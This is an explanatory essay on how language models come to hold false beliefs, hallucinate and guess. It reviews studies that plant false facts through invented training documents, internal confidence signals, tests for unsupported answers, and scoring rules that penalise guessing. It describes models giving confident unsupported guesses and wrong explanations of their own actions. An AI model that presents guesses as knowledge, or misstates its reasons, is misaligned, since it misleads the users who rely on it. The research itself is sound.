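A model with a false belief, in the behavioural sense, gives the same false answer when the question is reworded, usually with confidence, and its answers to related questions fit that belief. Suppose a model gives the wrong birth date for a chemist, 15 June 1950. If it has learned this date, it should also answer, in separate conversations, that her star sign is Gemini and that she turned 50 in 2000. If it invents a new date each time, it might answer Gemini in one conversation and Leo in the next.

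Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran tests like this on false facts they had planted in a model. One was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350 °F. They tested whether the model used this fact elsewhere by asking it to write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They tested whether it held to the fact under pressure by telling it that its training had included something false, and by having a second model argue with it over four turns. They also compared the model's internal activity on planted facts with its activity on true statements.

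The results depended on how the researchers planted the fact. When they only stated it in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. When they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, it usually kept to the fact under challenge, and its internal activity resembled that for genuine knowledge. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

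It is hard to say whether that model believed in the inverse cube law. Philosophers also dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if attributing it helps predict what the system will do. Slocum and colleagues cite Dennett as an inspiration, and by his standard their model did come to believe the claim about hot ovens. Someone who thinks a believer must aim at the truth could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything.

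*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) avoids the dispute by defining belief as behaving as if one believes. It describes how to train a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Such a belief might disappear as soon as someone edits the prompt. The behavioural definition also doesn't specify where an answer came from. If a model always made the same guess and reasoned from it consistently, it would count as having a false belief without having learned anything false.

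### How a model learns a falsehood

If many web pages repeat a misconception, a model can learn it the same way it learns a fact. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how models mimic human falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of hallucination. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

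A model can also learn a falsehood from text that is entirely true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago so often that the model has learned a strong association between them. The paper contrasts this with a model that gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a woman it has learned nothing about. Only the Obama answer uses something the model has learned about the person.

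### Why gaps lead to errors

Gaps would cause errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model can do the second task too, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold (1 divided by the number of possible errors) and as an error if it isn't. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. They then show that:

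Error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

A question asking for a birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the third term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would be enough to improve its predictions.

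If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can't distinguish the right date from a wrong one. It will be wrong half the time when classifying dates as right or wrong, so the formula implies that almost every date it produces for such people will be wrong. The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies mainly on the fact that the missing birthdays had no effect on training, so one could pick the true dates at random *after* training and the model would be exactly the same.

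The next step is to estimate how often such questions come up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Those 200 are 20% of the mentions, so about 20% of further mentions will concern people who haven't come up before. The share of facts seen exactly once therefore gives a rough lower bound on the hallucination rate after pretraining. The model can memorise the 200 birthdays it saw once. Its errors are about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and we use the 200 only to estimate how common those people are.

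The full result, which Kalai and colleagues prove with at least 99% probability, subtracts some further terms. For birthdays it is:

Hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. If 20% of a million examples are one-offs and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only about 8%. With a billion examples it is about 19%, so the simple rule of "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the lowest possible rate. It memorises every date it has seen and, when it answers a question about anyone else, picks a date at random.

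The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect hallucination to become more common if some of these assumptions are relaxed, for example if the text contains errors. Giving up calibration, however, can let a model avoid errors. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models.

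Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every invention either. Models often make up references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear in many places, such as journals, websites and CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Letter-counting errors also don't come from a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably gets such questions right by spelling the word out first.

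### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

To find out whether an error comes from a gap, researchers need to check what the model knows. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, did this for three small open models by asking each question six times, once at the lowest temperature and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and comparing the answers with the answer key. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as lacking the knowledge if none were. On the TriviaQA dataset, the models got all six right on about 66% of questions and none right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the figures were about 32% and 63%. The researchers left out the questions that fell in between, which made up less than 6% of either dataset.

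They then put the questions that a model had answered correctly six times into new prompts. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some contained typos and hinted that a mediocre result would do. Between 4% and 14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even harmless instructions had this effect. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not have been the only cause.

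Simhi and colleagues used steering to check how they had sorted the errors. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers, and they expected it to help only if the model already had the right answer stored. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had been able to answer, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions where it had scored zero out of six. The difference supports the sorting, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

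The study also sorts errors by certainty, which the researchers measured in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This gives four classes of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
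| **Model can give the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model never gives the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Of the models' errors on questions they could answer, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Training models to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. For about 20% of errors on such questions, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral-7B and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

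These errors show that a model can be confident in a wrong answer without holding a false belief. The model that confidently named the Arctic fox answered a slightly reworded prompt correctly six times out of six. Kim and colleagues would call the original error a semantic illusion.

Simhi and colleagues say that an error in the class they call "uninformed guess" may come from a falsehood the model has memorised or from confidently making something up. A score of zero out of six doesn't distinguish the two, because it doesn't depend on whether the six wrong answers agree. Even agreement would be weak evidence of a false belief, because a temperature of 0.5 makes a model more likely to repeat its most probable guess. Finding the false beliefs would require rewording the questions and asking related ones.

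### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it is guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, on questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

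One feature was active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active almost only for unknown names, such as a made-up player called Wilson Brown and a made-up film called *20 Angry Men*. Both features worked across all four types of name.

The features also affect what the model does. The chat version of the model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature for known names. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smallest model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the larger models. On average, strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the model's ability to produce the feature for unknown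 names reduced them a lot.

This suggests one way a model may come to fill a gap. If a name is familiar enough to activate the "known" feature, the model may answer even though it never learned the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues caused this error artificially, so their experiment doesn't show how often it happens on its own. A feature for names also doesn't indicate which facts about a person the model has learned. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a more specific signal that separates correct from incorrect recall of a fact before the model answers, and not just for unknown names.

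### Confidence and abstention

Even if researchers can measure a model's confidence, the model may not use it to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether it does in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

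GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. Abstaining this often lowered the share of all questions it answered correctly to 30%. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would skip far better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its internal activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it was unconfident, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. From the first setting to the second, the share of questions it got right rose from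 about 20% to 50%, but the share it got wrong also rose, from about 14% to 43%.

This is good evidence that something like confidence controls whether a model answers. It is slightly weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so a push in that direction could be expected to change how often the model abstains. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering. Abstention that depends on confidence can only help with errors that the model is unsure of, so it won't stop a model from stating a falsehood that it has learned thoroughly.

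### How well internal signals separate the errors

Cheang and colleagues tested this on two small open models, trying to distinguish errors like "Chicago", which draw on something the model has learned about the person, from errors like "Portland", which don't. They blocked information about the person's name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. In Llama-3-8B, 16% of the errors were associated. Associated errors were rare for obscure subjects but made up more than a quarter of the errors about the most popular ones.

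The researchers then tested how well five signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Internal activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
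| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected the unassociated errors well and the associated ones badly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Slocum and colleagues' finding that well-planted false facts look like genuine knowledge inside the model is consistent with this. This makes falsehoods harder to detect from internal activity, but a signal that shows whether the model is recalling anything is useful for finding confabulations in the reliability account's sense.

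The researchers didn't compare the two kinds of error. Since associated errors resemble correct answers and unassociated ones don't, the same signals would probably separate them fairly well. Part of the resemblance comes from the definition, which uses the average correct answer as its standard, but the researchers also found the resemblance in parts of the network they hadn't used to sort the errors. An associated error is also not quite the same as a false belief. The researchers took only one answer to each question, so they don't know whether the model would still answer "Chicago" if the question were reworded. They also put all the correct answers in one group, so any lucky guesses counted as recalled facts.

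The page views detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the internal signals did, although they contain no information about the model. A classifier trained on internal activity might therefore detect only that a question is obscure. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used one model's internal activity to predict whether another model would answer the same question correctly. This generally worked about as well as using the second model's own activity, largely because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the factual questions where the models differed, a model's own activity was about 5% better at predicting its success. It had no advantage on mathematics problems.

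## Testing whether a correct answer was supported

A model can give a chemist's correct birthday because it has learned the date or because it guessed, and most benchmarks score both the same. This matters more when a guess is likely to be right. Suppose a model has learned the answers to half the questions in a test and guesses at random on the rest. On birthday questions, hardly any of its correct answers will be guesses. On yes-or-no questions, it will get about 75% right, and a third of those correct answers will be lucky guesses.

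A model's wording is a poor guide to whether it is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out who or what they were about. The models attempted 471 answers, and 52% of these were wrong. They pointed out the missing information or stated what they were assuming in only 27 answers. They expressed some doubt in 27.3% of the wrong answers and 16.4% of the right ones, a difference too small to tell right guesses from wrong ones.

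An answer is supported if the model had sufficient evidence for it in its context, its tools or its learned knowledge. One correct answer can't show this, so a test has to vary the fact or the evidence and check whether the answer changes to match. Bernecker's condition for remembering works the same way. Researchers can change the facts in a constructed task, although they can't change a patient's past.

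### One prompt, two hidden worlds

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, small tables describing five candidates. In one type of task, a candidate qualifies only if every required field is "yes", but one field is missing from the table. The model has to name the only candidate who qualifies, or reply that the evidence doesn't establish one. In the prompt, Bronder told the model that a missing value means "unknown" and not "no", and that it shouldn't guess. The model could look up the missing value once.

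In one case, Lucas had a "yes" in all three required fields. Emma had two, and her third value was missing. The answer "Lucas" is correct only if that value is "no", because a "yes" would mean that two candidates qualify. The prompt is the same either way. The model wrote in its reasoning that a "yes" for Emma would mean two candidates qualified. It then left her out because it couldn't confirm the value, and answered "Lucas" without looking up the value.

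A program can detect such answers without knowing the missing value. It works out the correct answer for every value the missing field could have. If those answers differ, the model needed the missing value, and any name it gives without looking that value up is unsupported.

Bronder's first experiment had 64 cases in which the model needed the missing value. The model looked it up in 41 of them and declined to name anyone in two. In the other 21, it gave an unsupported name, which was wrong in 10 cases and right by accident in 11. An ordinary score would therefore be 54 out of 64 (84%), although only 43 of the answers (67%) were supported.

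Whenever the program detected an unsupported name, it fetched the missing value and let the model answer again. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 that had been correct by luck, which now had support. A program that responded only to wrong answers would have needed the answer key and would have left the 11 lucky answers unsupported.

The model might have changed its answers just because it got a second chance. To check this, Bronder ran a larger experiment with 512 new responses, 33 of which ended in an unsupported name. Bronder restored each of these 33 conversations to the point where the model had answered, then continued it in three ways.

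| What the look-up returned | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | Withdrew the answer in all 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | Kept the answer in all 33 cases |
| No value | Kept the answer in all 33 cases |

The three replies had the same length and differed in a single character. Bronder also changed what the characters stood for from task to task, so the model couldn't have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. The evidence, rather than the extra turn, therefore made the difference. The last row is also a bad sign, because the model stood by a name after a look-up that gave it no information.

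The first experiment also included 32 control cases in which the table already contained everything the model needed. Bronder deliberately added unnecessary evidence in 30 of them, and all 32 answers were still correct and supported at the end. The controls therefore show that the extra evidence didn't make good answers worse, but not how often the program would order unnecessary checks in ordinary use.

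Bronder tested only one other model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which looked up the missing value in all 512 responses. It never gave an unsupported name, so there was nothing to repair. Qwen's failures also depended heavily on chance. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported name, 29 did so on only one of two attempts. The tasks came from two related families of artificial tables. The detection program depends on having exactly one missing value and a short list of possibilities for it, and real questions rarely have both.

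### Knowing both facts in a comparison

Researchers can't hide a fact that a model learned in training, but they can ask about it separately. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The description broadly fits both men except for the last clause, which rules out Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had received the prize.

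If a model chooses correctly because it has learned the two facts, it should also answer both separate questions correctly. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 did so for only 62.15% of its correct choices. The table gives the same share for all eight settings, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 83% |
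| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have improved its results.

DeepSeek made 695 correct choices without getting both facts right, and in 665 of them it got exactly one right. Since one scientist in each pair fits the last clause and the other doesn't, getting exactly one right means it gave the same reply about both, for example that Einstein and Witten had both won the prize. Those replies give no reason to prefer either scientist, so DeepSeek must have chosen on some other basis.

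Hu and colleagues suggest that the model took a shortcut that happened to lead to the right person. It might, for example, associate the Gibbs Lecture more strongly with Witten than with Einstein, and choose Witten without settling the question of the prize. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the choices, because when DeepSeek had exactly one fact right, it picked the more famous scientist only 46% of the time. Chance could explain many of its successes, though, since it chose correctly on 59% of these questions and a coin flip would be right about 50% of the time. In the remaining 30 cases it had both facts backwards, so its correct choice contradicted its own replies.

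Even 62% may be too high. DeepSeek got both facts right on 1,741 questions but chose the wrong scientist on 600 of them. If those 600 errors came from blind guessing between two names, one would expect about 600 of the 1,141 correct choices, more than half, to be lucky guesses too. If a misleading association caused the errors, fewer of the correct choices would be lucky. The researchers also asked the separate yes-or-no questions only once, so a model could get those right or wrong by chance.

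With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, DeepSeek's error rate fell from 37% to 3%, so it could evidently make the comparison when given the facts. One could test more directly whether it was using what it had learned by reversing the last clause, so that the physicist did receive the Nobel Prize. A model that relied on the prize would switch its answer from Witten to Einstein, while one that relied on the lecture would answer "Witten" both times.

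### Correct actions with wrong explanations

Another way to check for support is to ask the model for its reasons. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 try to speed up ten small programs by changing the instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. On each attempt, the model saw some performance measurements, proposed a reason for the slowness, chose one of 12 types of change and saw the result. Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as correct if the measurement it concerned changed as the model predicted.

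The model's changes succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41% of the time. So in at least 31% of attempts, the change succeeded but the explanation was wrong. In one case, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

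The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network, where the measurements showed the problem much more directly. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60%. On one attempt, it correctly blamed unstable training on a switch to a different training method, but its remedy didn't work, and the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

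Chacón Sartori estimates that these percentages are uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points, because a coincidental change in a measurement can make a wrong explanation look right, and a correct explanation can concern something the measurements don't capture. The 72% may also depend on the set-up. In a further experiment that varied how many past attempts the model could see, the average success rate of its changes was at most 33%.

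Chacón Sartori calls the successes with wrong explanations epistemic luck. On this view, a model understands what it is doing only if it acts well *because of* a correct explanation. But a wrong explanation may only mean that the model described a good process badly. Chacón Sartori suggests that the changes worked because the training text contains decades of useful advice about compilers. If following that advice usually works, a reliabilist would say that the process was reliable and the successes weren't lucky. People can be in the same position, like the chess grandmasters Chacón Sartori mentions, who see the right move before working out why it is right.

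Testing the model on new programs could show whether its method was faulty or only its explanation. If its changes kept working, even on programs where cache misses weren't the problem, the method would be reliable and only the explanation would be wrong. If they worked on some programs but failed on most, the successes would look lucky.

The explanation is also an answer in its own right. If the model has no reliable basis for claiming that it has reduced cache misses, that claim is a confabulation, even if the change itself was well chosen. The claim could mislead a programmer into making the same change to every program with many cache misses.

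### A score for support

A benchmark can grade the answer and the evidence separately, then report how many correct answers lacked full support. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial research on the web. One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada in 2025 as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. To get full marks, a response must give the correct answer (72.45%), identify both sources (Meta's official disclosures and an industry report), give Meta's four quarterly figures and the industry total, and do the arithmetic correctly.

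Fifteen models gave 1,150 correct answers between them, and 201 of these (17.48%) lacked some of the required evidence. The rate ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. By the same formula, Qwen's rate in Bronder's first experiment was 11 out of 54, or about 20%. The two figures measure slightly different things because *FinFIRST* has another model judge only the final response, so a model that found the right document but didn't mention it would lose marks for a bad report.

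This kind of scoring takes a lot of expert work. More than 50 finance experts wrote the questions and specified the answer, sources and calculations for each. A second expert then solved every question from scratch. Only 9.78% of the candidate questions passed the checks, leaving 123.

In other fields, it is harder to say how much evidence is enough. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that read interviews and predict whether a person has particular symptoms of depression. A model might correctly predict that someone has no trouble sleeping even though the interview never mentions sleep, perhaps because most people in the dataset sleep well. In a test on 87 items, 69.2% to 96.9% of correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the interview, depending on the model and prompt.

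That is partly because the interviews contain so little evidence. Across the whole collection, 82.8% of the items lacked enough evidence to support a judgement. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of a sound assessment, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show how the models reached their predictions. Requiring a quotation from the patient didn't solve the problem. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced the number of unsupported answers, but the models then answered only 35% to 68% of the items.

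There was no agreed standard for sufficient evidence, so Xu and colleagues combined the judgements of three models. They tested these models on interviews they had altered in ways that should change the verdict, such as by attributing a symptom to someone else. No model got more than a third of any type of alteration right, while human annotators got 80% to 92%. They also had two people label 120 items, with a third person settling disagreements. By these labels, an average of 79.1% of the correct predictions lacked support, close to the 81.8% from the models' combined judgements. The models were good enough for estimating the overall rate, but scoring individual answers would require human judgement.

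Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measure the sufficiency of evidence by how often a model answers correctly with it. They give the model the same question with different parts of the evidence and sample several answers each time. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another that knows less. This method removes the need to decide in advance which parts are enough, though someone still has to supply the correct answer and divide up the evidence.

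On a single question, however, this measure can count a lucky guess as a supported answer. A model that outputs "no trouble sleeping" for every patient will be right every time about a patient who sleeps well, even if the interview never mentions sleep. Detecting the guess requires averaging over many patients whose interviews are equally uninformative. Li and colleagues do something similar by training a model to predict its success rate from the evidence alone. But a predicted success rate of 70% doesn't establish whether an answer was supported. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough before a benchmark can mark each answer as supported or unsupported.

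## Scoring rules that put a price on guessing

Checking the evidence behind every answer takes experts or specially built tasks. Keeping an ordinary test and changing how it awards points is much easier. A new scoring rule can make guessing a losing strategy, though it can't show which correct answers were lucky.

### Why guessing pays under plain accuracy

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better when it is right.

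In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have a probability above 0, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

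Guessing can raise a model's score substantially. Ravikumar (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026) points out that a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. A model that knows half the answers on such a test scores 50% if it abstains on the rest and about 62% if it guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found a real example in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy because it got 20.6% of the questions right, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it abstained on the other 63.2%.

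GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%, when the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should always make its best guess. GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 percentage points of accuracy, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. When it was free to abstain, 43% of its answers had been right. Its abstentions had mostly been sensible, but the accuracy score had counted them all as failures.

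### Taking points off for errors

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means that p(1 + L) > L, or:

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With L = 1, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

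Giving credit for abstentions instead of taking points off for errors produces the same threshold. If an abstention earns t points and an error earns 0, answering earns p on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is above t. The two rules differ only in scale, since subtracting t from the scores 1, t and 0 and then dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Points with a penalty (right, abstained, wrong) | Points with credit for abstaining |
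|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1, 0, −3 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1, 0, −9 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

Examiners have long used such rules on people. The preprint lists Indian entrance exams such as the JEE and NEET, American mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess score 0 on average. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty has to be a full point to have the same effect, so blind guessing loses points on average only if L is above 1.

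To see the effect on a ranking, suppose two models take a 100-question test and each can answer 40 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 60 and gets six right, while the other abstains on all of them.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 46 | 54 | 0 | 46 | −8 | −116 | −440 |
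| Model that abstains | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The guesses are right 10% of the time, so the first model scores higher only when the threshold is below 10%, which means a penalty of less than 1/9.

Each of the six lucky guesses earns a full point, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing lowers the total score because the 54 wrong guesses lose more points than the six correct ones gain. The penalty therefore deters guessing on average, but the score doesn't show which six of the 46 correct answers were guesses.

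The total also mixes guesses with false beliefs. With L = 1, a third model that had learned correct answers to 70 questions and false answers to the other 30 would score 40, the same as the model that abstained. Ravikumar proposes reporting correct, wrong and abstained answers separately, which would distinguish these two models. He would also exclude safety refusals from the abstention count, since a model may refuse to give dangerous instructions that it has learned.

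Even with a penalty for wrong answers, a model should sometimes answer when it is uncertain. With L = 1, a model that is 60% sure should answer, although it will be wrong four times in ten. Choosing a threshold means choosing how reliable a process must be before its answers are worth having. Goldman left that number vague in his theory of justification.

### Scoring stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and score that number. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it and averages the squares over all the answers. Lower scores are better. For an answer given with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

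If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can influence only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p, so it does best by stating its true chance of being right.

In the example of 100 questions, suppose the guessing model gives every answer with 100% confidence. Each of its 54 errors adds 1 to the total, so its Brier score is 54/100, or 0.54. If it instead gives 100% for the 40 known answers and 10% for the 60 guesses, its score falls to 0.054. Its accuracy remains 46% and its score with L = 1 remains −8, because the answers are the same. The Brier score measures whether the model's confidence separates known answers from guesses, even when it never abstains. It also distinguishes an answer given with 55% confidence from one given with 99%, while a penalty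 of 1 makes both worth giving.

If the model's stated confidence of 10% is accurate, it also shows readers that the six lucky answers came from a process that usually fails. Yet each of these correct answers worsens the Brier score more than a wrong answer would, adding 0.81 rather than 0.01.

Like good calibration, a good Brier score doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gives every invented birthday a confidence of 1 in 365 will score about 0.003 on average, far better than the 0.054 of a model that knew 40 answers. Ravikumar wants benchmarks to report the Brier score beside accuracy, which would show how few answers such a model gets right.

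Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to calibration error, which the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports as a possible sign of confabulation. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if its answers are all wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right. The Brier score also ranks the always-wrong model above the always-right one. Kalai and colleagues would often prefer a model to withhold a doubtful answer, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

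### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine of them score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking answer with a falsehood in it. Automatic graders can add to the problem because they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

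Mistakes in the answer key are another reason to give models credit for abstaining. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When the key is wrong, a model earns a point for matching the mistake and nothing for declining to answer.

Some benchmarks reward caution. In one question from a bias benchmark, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of well-known benchmarks than add more specialised ones. Their sample of ten benchmarks is small, but these were among the ones developers cared about most. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for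 example, included results for several of them.

### Stating the rules in the question

Earlier work usually applied error penalties only when marking the answers. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For example, the rubric might deduct 3 points for an error, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

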